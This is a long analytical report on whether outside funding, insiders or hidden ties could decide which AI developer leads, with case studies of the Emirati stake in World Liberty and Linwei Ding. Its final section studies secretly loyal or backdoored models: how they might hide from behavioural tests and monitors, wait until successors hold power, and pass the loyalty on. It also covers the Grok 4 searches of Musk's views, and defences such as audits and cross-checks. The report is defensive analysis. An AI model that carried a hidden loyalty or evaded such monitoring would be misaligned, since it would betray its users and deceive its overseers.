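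Followers have managed this with far less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about an eighth of the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored about four points higher nine months later, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. If progress depended only on a developer's own compute, with an exponent of 0.5, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute would fall almost eight months further behind every year. The open-weight lag has not grown nearly that fast, probably because followers learn from what leaders publish and sell. The five-month example therefore probably overstates how long an ordinary lead would last while ideas still spread.

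The top position has also changed often. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. These figures count models, so they include a change even when a developer replaces its own leading model. Open models are also following closed ones more quickly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

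Frequent changes of leader could mean that resources matter little or that the leading developers have similar resources. If the second explanation is right, a large enough gift to one of them could end these changes.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Davidson and colleagues point out that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but released it only in June. An assessor with legal powers should therefore ask each developer when it first used its models internally.

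### If AI systems take over AI research

Davidson and colleagues claim that the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead. In support, they estimate a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after full automation, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. If that happened, a developer that reached full automation four months before its nearest rival would be about as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a model from three years earlier.

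Davidson and Houlden later explained how they reached such figures:

| Progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60 per cent | About 40 per cent |
| At least 10 years | About 20 per cent | About 10 per cent |

Davidson and Houlden imagine a developer that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. The AI systems improve the software, which makes them more productive at improving it further. Davidson and Houlden run many simulations of this scenario with different values for three main inputs.

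One input is the immediate speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so at the median, AI as a whole would advance four times as fast as in recent years. A four-month lead would then grow to about 16 months by the time the rival automated its own research. Making three years of progress in four months would require software to advance 18 times as fast on average, so either the initial speed-up must be larger than the median or progress must keep accelerating.

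Whether software progress keeps accelerating depends on the return to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4, based on image recognition data. They raise it to 4 because better training methods also make models more capable, then lower it to 1.2 to allow for fixed compute and for discoveries becoming harder to make. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and a slightly different judgement at any step could put the median below 1.

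The remaining input is how much software could improve before reaching its physical limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes room for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements in efficiency. In a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, a co-author accepted that this range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. The paper warns against trusting its exact numbers.

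Even a huge lead might not be permanent. If the leader's progress slowed as it neared the limits of software improvement, a rival that automated its research four months later could close much of the gap, unless the leader had used those four months to stop the rival.

### Whether this feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated in September 2026 whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or compute. Their test multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

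- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which gives 1.
- The response of research to AI is the proportional increase in research effort when models improve by one ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The response of AI to better algorithms is about 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds some 6.5 ECI points.

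For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each ECI point must therefore raise productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. A rough comparison comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is compound growth of about 9 per cent per point. Staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably lower still. On this evidence, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

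The margin is sensitive to the assumption that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent, if everything else stayed the same. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

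They also think the feedback is getting stronger. In one comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. An average over the period since early 2025 may therefore understate the current effect.

This evidence makes it less likely that a short lead was already turning into a runaway one in late 2026. It does not refute Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which begins only after full automation. Full automation could also speed up progress greatly without causing continuous acceleration, and a four-month lead would still grow in that case.

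The objections to rapid acceleration have different consequences for outside backing. If AI systems improve mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, a leader in AI research might gain little advantage in politics or war. If AI systems need many experiments to make progress, compute will limit how fast even an automated laboratory can move. That would make a runaway lead less likely, but whoever could supply more compute would have greater influence over who led, so a chip supplier might matter more than any investor.

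### Whether backing one developer would make the race safer

A defender of the support might argue that a clear leader can be careful and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model for testing this argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

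A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team has a level of enmity, e, towards the others. At e = 0 it does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams choose their levels of safety so that none could do better by changing only its own level.

The results depend on the number of teams, n, and on what the teams know. The percentages below come from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

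| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the runner-up, divided by e | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each feels more pressure to cut corners. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

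In this table, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will take risks to stay in front. When enmity is low, though, information that all teams share can be safer than information each team keeps to itself.

When every developer knows the others' capabilities, backing the leader makes it safer. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Support that raised the lead to 0.8 would reduce that chance to 20 per cent. Backing the runner-up raises the chance of disaster unless the runner-up ends up further ahead than it was originally behind.

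The benefit can disappear if the support also makes rivals more hostile. In the model, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so if a state's backing doubles both, the leader is no more careful than before. Covert support may also fail to reduce risk-taking, since rivals that do not know how far behind they are have no reason to stop neglecting safety. The model does not cover that case directly, because it assumes all teams have the same kind of information.

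The model's biggest omission for this purpose is that it ignores what the winner does afterwards. It counts a successful AI project as a good outcome for the winner even if a few people use it to seize power. Backing one developer could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the concentration of power. The model also leaves out regulators, who could reduce the danger without choosing a winner by requiring precautions from every team.

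### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Money and compute that each developer has | Contracts and filings record part of it, but outsiders mostly estimate the compute used in recent training runs |
| What would have happened without the support | A judgement, which older documents can support |
| The exponent r in the contest formula | A guess |
| The effect of extra compute on the pace of progress | Researchers' opinions and modelling assumptions |
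| The lag of open-weight models | Measured, at about three to seven months depending on the test |
| The lead of models that developers have not released | Known only to the developers |
| The research gained from a better AI model | Almost no data beyond what staff say about themselves |
| Enmity between developers and the value of μ | No measurements |

An assessor can still get a useful answer by trying the whole plausible range of r. Suppose a deal would give a developer 20 per cent more compute than its only serious rival, and the two would otherwise be level. The developer's chance of winning would rise from 50 per cent to 55 at r = 1 and to 67 at r = 4. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be a little over a month ahead after a year. In ordinary conditions, that deal is unlikely to decide who leads at any plausible value of r.

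The answer could change if the developer fully automated its research during that month. At the pace of three years' progress in four months, a one-month lead would amount to nine months of progress at the earlier rate. An assessor should therefore ask both developers what share of their research is already done by AI systems without help, and repeat the estimate whenever that share rises sharply.

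## Looking for hidden funding, insiders and undisclosed ties

If a backer secretly pays for a developer's chips or passes it a rival's research, outsiders will underestimate that developer and may misjudge who will lead. Secrecy can be legal, though, and many private investors dislike publicity. An assessor therefore has to find out both whether a tie exists and whether the law required anyone to disclose it.

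### How people hide support

| Channel | Who gains | Records to check | What an assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee investors and layered funds | The backer gains influence without scrutiny, and the developer gains money | Ownership filings and bank transfers | The person behind the nominee, and private agreements on how to vote |
| Undisclosed business with officials | The official or a relative gains income, and the backer may gain a favourable decision | Financial disclosures, procurement files and licence files | Relatives' companies, and jobs promised for later |
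| Political spending through intermediaries | Candidates gain help, and the donor may gain friendlier laws | Election and lobbying reports | Donors behind a non-profit, and what lobbyists said in private |
| Placed or recruited employees | The employee gains money or status, and the backer gains information | Personnel security reviews, access logs and whistleblower reports | Loyalties that formed after hiring, and plans that no colleague saw |
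| Stolen technical work | The favoured developer saves research time | Download logs, technical documents and pitches to investors | Knowledge that someone carried out in their head |

An owner can hide behind a nominee, which holds shares in its own name for somebody else, or behind a chain of funds. Suppose a state owns 60 per cent of fund A, fund A owns 60 per cent of fund B, and fund B owns 40 per cent of a developer, with votes in proportion to each stake. Multiplying the stakes gives the state's share of the developer's profits, which is 0.6 × 0.6 × 40, or 14.4 per cent. But if a majority stake is enough to control each fund, the state decides how fund B casts all 40 per cent of the votes, so the multiplied figure understates its control.

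A backer can also avoid disclosure by splitting its holding among several funds. If investors must report stakes of 5 per cent or more, five funds with 4.9 per cent each can together hold 24.5 per cent without a filing. Disclosure laws often require investors who act together to add up their stakes, but someone first has to show that they are acting together. Shared addresses, lenders or signatories are useful leads.

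Political money can pass through a similar chain. In the United States, super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors. Some non-profits can also spend on politics and usually do not have to name theirs. If a company gives to a non-profit that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may list only the non-profit. Reports of donations made in the last weeks before an election also arrive too late to inform voters.

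The AI industry publicly disclosed much of its spending on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic, which supports stricter rules, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit. Neither contribution is evidence of a bargain with a candidate. But Anthropic chose to announce its gift, and a donor that preferred secrecy could have given to the same kind of non-profit without announcing it.

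Employees can give away a developer's work in conversation, without copying a file or leaving a trace in a download log. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The experts consulted for the report considered spying through people highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, a rival that obtained a year's worth of insights would benefit about as much as if it had tripled its compute.

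Vetting catches only some of these people. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) recalls that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Financial investigation, human sources and an interagency inquiry eventually exposed him. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI's own counterintelligence work for more than two decades, and the FBI caught him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source.

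Few developers could run that kind of investigation alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can run their own insider-threat programmes, but that the strictest protection includes vetting staff to government standards and may need government help. However, a government that vets a developer's staff can influence who works there, and that government may itself be the outside backer. Vetting also would not reveal a loyalty that an insider had built into a model. Detecting that requires separate tests.

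### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's crypto company

According to Weiss (2026), two associates of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a crypto company run by Donald Trump's family, four days before Trump took office in January 2025. Tahnoon is the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX. EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* identifies the buyer as Aryam Investment 1, a Tahnoon-backed company that agreed to take 49 per cent. Trump's son Eric signed for the family, and nobody announced the deal, according to ForkLog's *WSJ Reveals Secret UAE Fund Acquisition of 49% in Trump Family Crypto*.

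The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase about a year later. By then, American officials had approved chip exports for G42's campus near Abu Dhabi. The same man therefore had an interest in both a Trump family business and a decision by Trump's government, and the public did not know this while officials were deciding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company also has close ties to Steve Witkoff, one of Trump's most prominent advisers.

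A World Liberty spokesman has confirmed the transaction. Trump has repeatedly denied that his crypto businesses create conflicts of interest. The suspicion that the money helped to buy chips is unproven, and the published accounts describe no message or contract connecting the two.

Timing should change an assessor's mind only a little. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10 per cent probability of a bargain, or odds of 1 to 9. A purchase just before the inauguration is consistent with a bargain, but also with an investor wanting general goodwill or expecting the family's business to become more valuable once Trump took office. If the timing is twice as likely with a bargain as without one, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18 per cent. A message from an official making chips conditional on the investment might be 50 times as likely with a bargain. Together with the timing, it would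 raise the odds to 100 to 9, or 92 per cent.

Several records could provide stronger evidence than the dates. The contract and bank transfers would show whether the $500 million stayed in the company or went to its existing owners. Licence files might show whether officials who knew of the purchase overruled security staff, or whether the UAE got better terms than a similar country that had bought nothing. Financial disclosures would be less useful. American officials must generally declare their own interests and those of a spouse and dependent children, but not those of adult children. Officials who declare shares in a company also need not say who else has bought into it.

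A conflict of interest can justify action without proof of a bargain. An official with a financial tie to the UAE's national security adviser should not decide whether that adviser's company gets chips, even if nobody promised anything. Handing the decision to someone else is easy when the official is junior but much harder when the official is a president, who supervises everyone who might make it instead.

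### What Linwei Ding took, and for whom

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was found guilty of stealing from the company, but no state was shown to have backed him. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, covering Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Around June 2022 he was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

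Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it look as if he was at the office. Checking the card records against travel records or login locations could have exposed this.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September he sentenced Ding to about a year in prison for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the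 acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law did not require prosecutors to prove that China had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reports. They had to prove what Ding knew or intended while he was taking the files, but some of their most striking evidence dates from later. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China match the international level of computing power. The application suggests that he wanted state support by then, but it is weak evidence of what he intended when he began uploading files about 18 months earlier.

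Before the trial, Chhabria let the espionage charges proceed because the government had adequately alleged that Ding intended to benefit state bodies. But he doubted the broader theory that Ding meant to help China, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing", as quoted by PYMNTS. Someone who steals to start a company may court a government for the same reason he courts investors. Direct evidence of a backer would be a payment, an instruction or a documented relationship. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually rely on such evidence to prove intent.

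The State Department used a different power when it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms on 19 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for shares. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning. A share register or bank transfer could probably show whether it invested. Officials may have feared that a warning would let the firms move their money. But Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the penalty fell mainly on MiraclePlus and its affiliates.

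### How false accusations can help a rival

Companies sometimes steal technology. In November 2026 an American jury convicted the Chinese company Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud but acquitted it of racketeering, according to Engadget's *Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, US jury rules*. Huawei plans to appeal.

But investigators have made serious mistakes. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI put Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, under surveillance for two years after he refused to spy for the US government. Prosecutors then tried him on charges of deceiving NASA about his work in China, though some of the government's evidence showed that he had made no effort to hide it. The jury did not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him.

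An accusation can damage a company long before a court rules on it. The US Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua as a threat to national security. More than five years later, a judge found it not guilty of economic espionage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Officials can restrict trade on less evidence than a conviction needs, so the acquittal does not prove that the blacklisting was wrong. But the wait was long for the chip industry, and in the meantime Micron, the American company whose data Jinhua allegedly took, faced less of a threat from a competitor.

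Anyone who wants to help one developer therefore has a reason to encourage suspicion of another. A government can do this without inventing evidence. It can leak news of an investigation, delay a clearance or ask customers whether they have considered the risk. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under a law that requires no hostile motive, which shows that a security label can keep a company out of defense work without any proof of disloyalty. Officials can also gain from lifting suspicion, as they may have when they vouched for Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

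Screening also produces many false alarms because real agents are rare. Suppose two of a developer's 2,000 employees work for a foreign backer, and a screening method flags both of them along with 2 per cent of the others. It will flag about 42 people, 40 of them innocent. A flag is therefore a reason to review someone's access and finances, but a poor reason to dismiss them. Flagging people by nationality would be worse, because it would single out many innocent researchers and miss every recruit from the developer's own country.

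An assessor can guard against misuse of an accusation by asking who would gain if people believed it, and whether investigators treat similar ties to other countries the same way. In 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions, so an accusation can be accurate even if the prosecution is selective.

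### How much evidence each action needs

The evidence needed to act on a suspicion depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let H be the harm an action would prevent if the suspicion is true, and C the harm it would cause if the suspicion is false. The action is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is true exceeds C / (C + H). Suppose that keeping an official out of a decision prevents 9 units of harm if the suspicion is true and causes 1 unit if it is false. The threshold is then 10 per cent. If wrongly excluding a developer would do as much harm as the hidden tie would, the threshold is 50 per cent.

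C should include the advantage that rivals gain from a mistaken exclusion. The threshold should also be higher than the formula gives, because the people who estimate these harms may want the developer gone. The standards proposed below for each level of severity follow this reasoning.

| Action | Evidence to require | How the cases compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and order people to keep records | A specific lead that someone can check | The timing of the World Liberty purchase is enough |
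| Remove an official from a decision, or suspend an employee's access | A reliable record of an undisclosed tie or a serious breach | The confirmed Emirati stake and Ding's uploads are enough |
| Block a deal, revoke a clearance or sanction a company | Two independent kinds of evidence that make the harmful tie clearly more likely than not, and a chance for the accused to answer | The claim against MiraclePlus needs share or bank records |
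| Exclude a developer from a market or force out its leaders | Strong evidence of the tie and of why milder steps would fail, reviewed by someone with nothing to gain | A foreign investor or a relative abroad is not enough |
| Imprison someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of every part of the offence, including any intention it requires | The judge upheld Ding's theft convictions but not those for espionage |

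Two newspapers that rely on the same leaked document count as one source. Confirmation from the company adds more, because the company had reason to deny the story if it could. A whistleblower's report can justify questions by itself, but it may reflect a grudge or only part of the facts, so stronger action needs evidence from another source.

Waiting for better evidence can make the harm permanent. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If a developer learned that an employee was about to leave with its most valuable research, a court could reasonably freeze the files and the employee's accounts on weaker evidence than usual. The order should expire within days unless investigators find stronger evidence.

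## Testing AI models for loyalty to an undisclosed party

An assessor who suspects that someone has trained a model to serve an undisclosed party has to examine the model itself and the developer's records of how its staff trained it. Bank records and personnel files will not reveal such training.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an AI system that helps a ministry choose suppliers keeps recommending one cloud company. There are at least four possible explanations:

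- **Disclosed instruction:** the ministry told the system to prefer that company because of an existing contract, and the documentation says so.
- **Accidental bias:** the training data happened to contain more praise of this company than of its rivals.
- **Backdoor:** someone trained the model to give a fixed response to a fixed signal.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trained the model to advance the company's interests, and the model works out for itself what would help.

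Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* why the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty matters for detection. If the model judges for itself when to act, it may have no fixed trigger, so methods that search for one may find nothing.

Kwon and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" more broadly in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call the party that the model serves its "principal". In a summary of their work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, they write that these loyalties vary in how broadly they activate and how wide a range of actions they cover.

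| | Narrow range of actions | Wide range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activates narrowly | The model praises a company's product whenever one particular topic comes up | When that topic comes up, the model chooses whatever response would help the company most |
| Activates broadly | The model adds a favourable remark about the company wherever one would fit | The model looks for ways to help the company in all its work and decides how to use them |

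A narrow loyalty that needs a trigger is much like a backdoor that favours a particular party. *AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, reserves the term "secret loyalty" for models that scheme broadly for their principal without needing a trigger. This difference in definition explains some apparent disagreements about whether secret loyalties are already possible, since researchers have built narrow ones but have not shown that anyone can build the broadest kind.

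### Who might want one, and in which model

A foreign state could use a secretly loyal model to influence the offices that rely on it. A company executive could gain influence over every customer. An official could get systems that favour him without making an open request that might provoke courts or voters. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee says he is most concerned about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training and can bypass some security rules.

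An outside backer could be the principal too, if a recruited insider or a cooperative executive gave it access to the training process.

The model's role matters as much as the principal's identity. A secretly loyal customer-service product can affect only its own users, and only until the company retires it, but a model that helps build later models could pass the loyalty on to them. Banerjee thinks such a model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and act only when its successors had real power. He expects AI systems to be able to do this before they gain other dangerous abilities, such as superhuman persuasion or control of robots.

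When a model tries to pass a hidden loyalty to its successors, defenders get more chances to catch it. Kwon notes that a loyal model can help its principal in many ways but can reach its successors only through the development process. Suppose the checks on each new generation have a 20 per cent chance of finding the loyalty. If the checks are independent, the loyalty's chance of surviving five generations is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. But if every check relies on the same compromised monitoring system, a loyalty that escapes the first check may escape them all. A developer should therefore use different monitoring systems for different generations, preferably from different suppliers.

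### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Kwon and colleagues cite one case of a deployed model that consulted a particular person's views. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. An Associated Press report confirmed this, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

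The computer scientist Simon Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. Willison's *Grok* (2025) describes how he asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning Grok displayed included a search of Musk's posts on X, and the model answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

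The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked about Israel and Palestine, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Grok gave Willison a long comparison of both sides when he asked whom "one" should support rather than whom Grok supported.

Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok treated Musk's views as relevant to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, it had said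 it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

The evidence points to an accident. The model displayed its searches, the behaviour depended on small changes in wording, and xAI published its correction. But the explanation came from xAI, whose owner the behaviour favoured, and outsiders could not check the training data. The new instruction also does not show that the tendency has gone. A better test of the promised fix would be to remove that instruction and ask the same questions again.

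### What each defence can show

| Defence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who changed what | Who approved each change, and whether the model in use is the one that auditors tested | That the people who approved the changes were honest |
| Checks on training data | Material that promotes one party, and where it came from | That material which looks harmless had no effect |
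| Behavioural tests | Unequal treatment of one party in the situations tested | What the model would do in other situations |
| Examination of model internals | That the model represents one party differently from similar ones | Whether the difference is loyalty or ordinary knowledge, at least with present methods |
| Independent auditors with deep access | Whether the developer's own findings are correct | What happened at stages that nobody recorded |
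| Monitoring in use | Harmful actions as they occur, which staff can then block | Small favours that each look reasonable |

Records can show whether customers are using the model that the auditors examined. A developer can compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights and compare it later with the code for the model in service. Any alteration to the weights changes the code. This comparison is much harder during training because the weights change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people approve each release. Executives can often override such rules, so Kwon and colleagues would hold executives to the same access restrictions as everyone else.

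In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson describes three levels of protection. At the weakest, a developer only audits the finished model. At the next, it also prevents anyone from replacing the audited model with another. At the strongest, it also keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. In January 2026 he suspected that frontier developers were still at the weakest level. He thinks they are more likely than not to reach the strongest level before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe, partly because AI systems could do much of the engineering.

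Checking all that data is difficult. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If a filter wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good data, which could make the model less capable. Kwon expects a broad loyalty to require more training data than a simple backdoor, so filters may have more opportunities to catch it. But researchers have found that models can acquire attitudes from material that seems unrelated to those attitudes. Nobody knows whether a model could also acquire a complicated, long-term loyalty that way.

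Behavioural tests are cheaper and don't require the developer's records. An assessor can ask the model questions that differ only in whose interests are at stake. Suppose its answers favour one executive in 560 of 1,000 disputes, and a comparable executive in 500 of 1,000 otherwise identical ones. If the model treated both alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the first executive's favour about once in 280 comparisons.

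This result is weaker evidence when more people are tested. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 people if he includes technical staff with access to training. An assessor who tested 25 innocent people this way would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing 2,000 would produce about seven false alarms. An assessor who finds a gap should therefore test again with new questions. Even a gap that persists may be accidental bias, since the press may have written more favourably about one of the two executives.

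A test that finds no loyalty is weaker evidence than one that finds it. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model with a broad loyalty might act only when the stakes are high. Examining the model's internals could help. A loyal model that decides not to act still has to consider whether acting would help its principal, and Kwon suggests looking for signs of that reasoning. But any capable model has extensive knowledge of famous people, and investigators have to distinguish this knowledge from loyalty. A narrow loyalty may also leave fewer traces than a broad one.

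Auditors' access to a model makes a large difference to what they can find. In an experiment described in FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Those with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the successful auditors identified the goal after finding the training data used to implant it. An audit contract should therefore guarantee access to the training data. Most outside auditors can only question the model, so a developer's statement that its model has passed an independent audit is weak evidence unless the assessor knows what access the auditors had.

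Staff can monitor a model even if they cannot prove that it has no hidden loyalty. They can log its actions, restrict what it can reach and require approval for important steps. They can also have models from different developers check one another's work, because a principal who has compromised one developer has probably not compromised them all. This cross-checking would fail if one developer pulled so far ahead that no other developer's model could check its model's work, which Banerjee thinks more likely than not. Monitoring also works poorly against slight favouritism. If a model used in thousands of offices always lists one policy option first, nobody in any single office is likely to notice.

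Banerjee suggests monitoring people as well as models. Anyone who uses an automated researcher to create a secret loyalty has to tell it what to do, probably in ordinary language. Logs of those instructions may be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI system. They will help only if the person reading them does not report to the person giving the instructions.

### What a positive result proves

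A test can show whom a model favours, but not who created the loyalty. A rival could plant a crude loyalty to a foreign investor to discredit both the investor and the developer. The developer might also have created the tendency by accident, as xAI apparently did.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives two clues to whether a model's loyalty was intentional. An accident is more plausible if the principal is prominent in the training data, so loyalty to a famous founder is weaker evidence of intent than loyalty to an obscure engineer. A loyalty that seems designed to escape notice is stronger evidence of intent than an obvious one, because there is no reason to expect an accidental tendency to be well hidden.

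An assessor can act in stages. Unequal treatment that persists in a second test is enough to justify restricting the model's access to sensitive work, preserving the training records and stopping the model from helping to train its successors. The last of these could prevent great harm and would do little damage if the suspicion proved wrong. Accusing a backer requires evidence from outside the model, such as a log of who added the relevant data and a payment or message that links that person to the backer.

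### Why a government may not look for loyalty to itself

The executive branch holds much of the US government's ability to test models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testing teams. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argue that these bodies have good reason to look for models loyal to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for models loyal to the executive branch's own leaders, who would benefit from them.

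The executive branch also has power over developers through contracts, export licences and competition law. An official may not need to ask for a model that favours him, because a company that depends on the government's decisions in these areas can guess what he wants.

FAI cites a precedent from social media. Officials in the Biden White House pressed platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation, and publicly raised the possibility of changing the platforms' legal protection. Two lower courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case is evidence that officials have pressured companies that carry information, but not that any official has asked for a secretly loyal model.

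The conflict of interest is real, but people within an executive branch have different interests. Career staff may report a model's loyalty even if their political superiors would prefer to keep it, and a new president has a strong reason to look for models loyal to the previous one. Elections provide less protection if the model is loyal to the presidency itself, because each new president would inherit the benefit. They also provide little protection if the model's loyalty helps a president stay in office.

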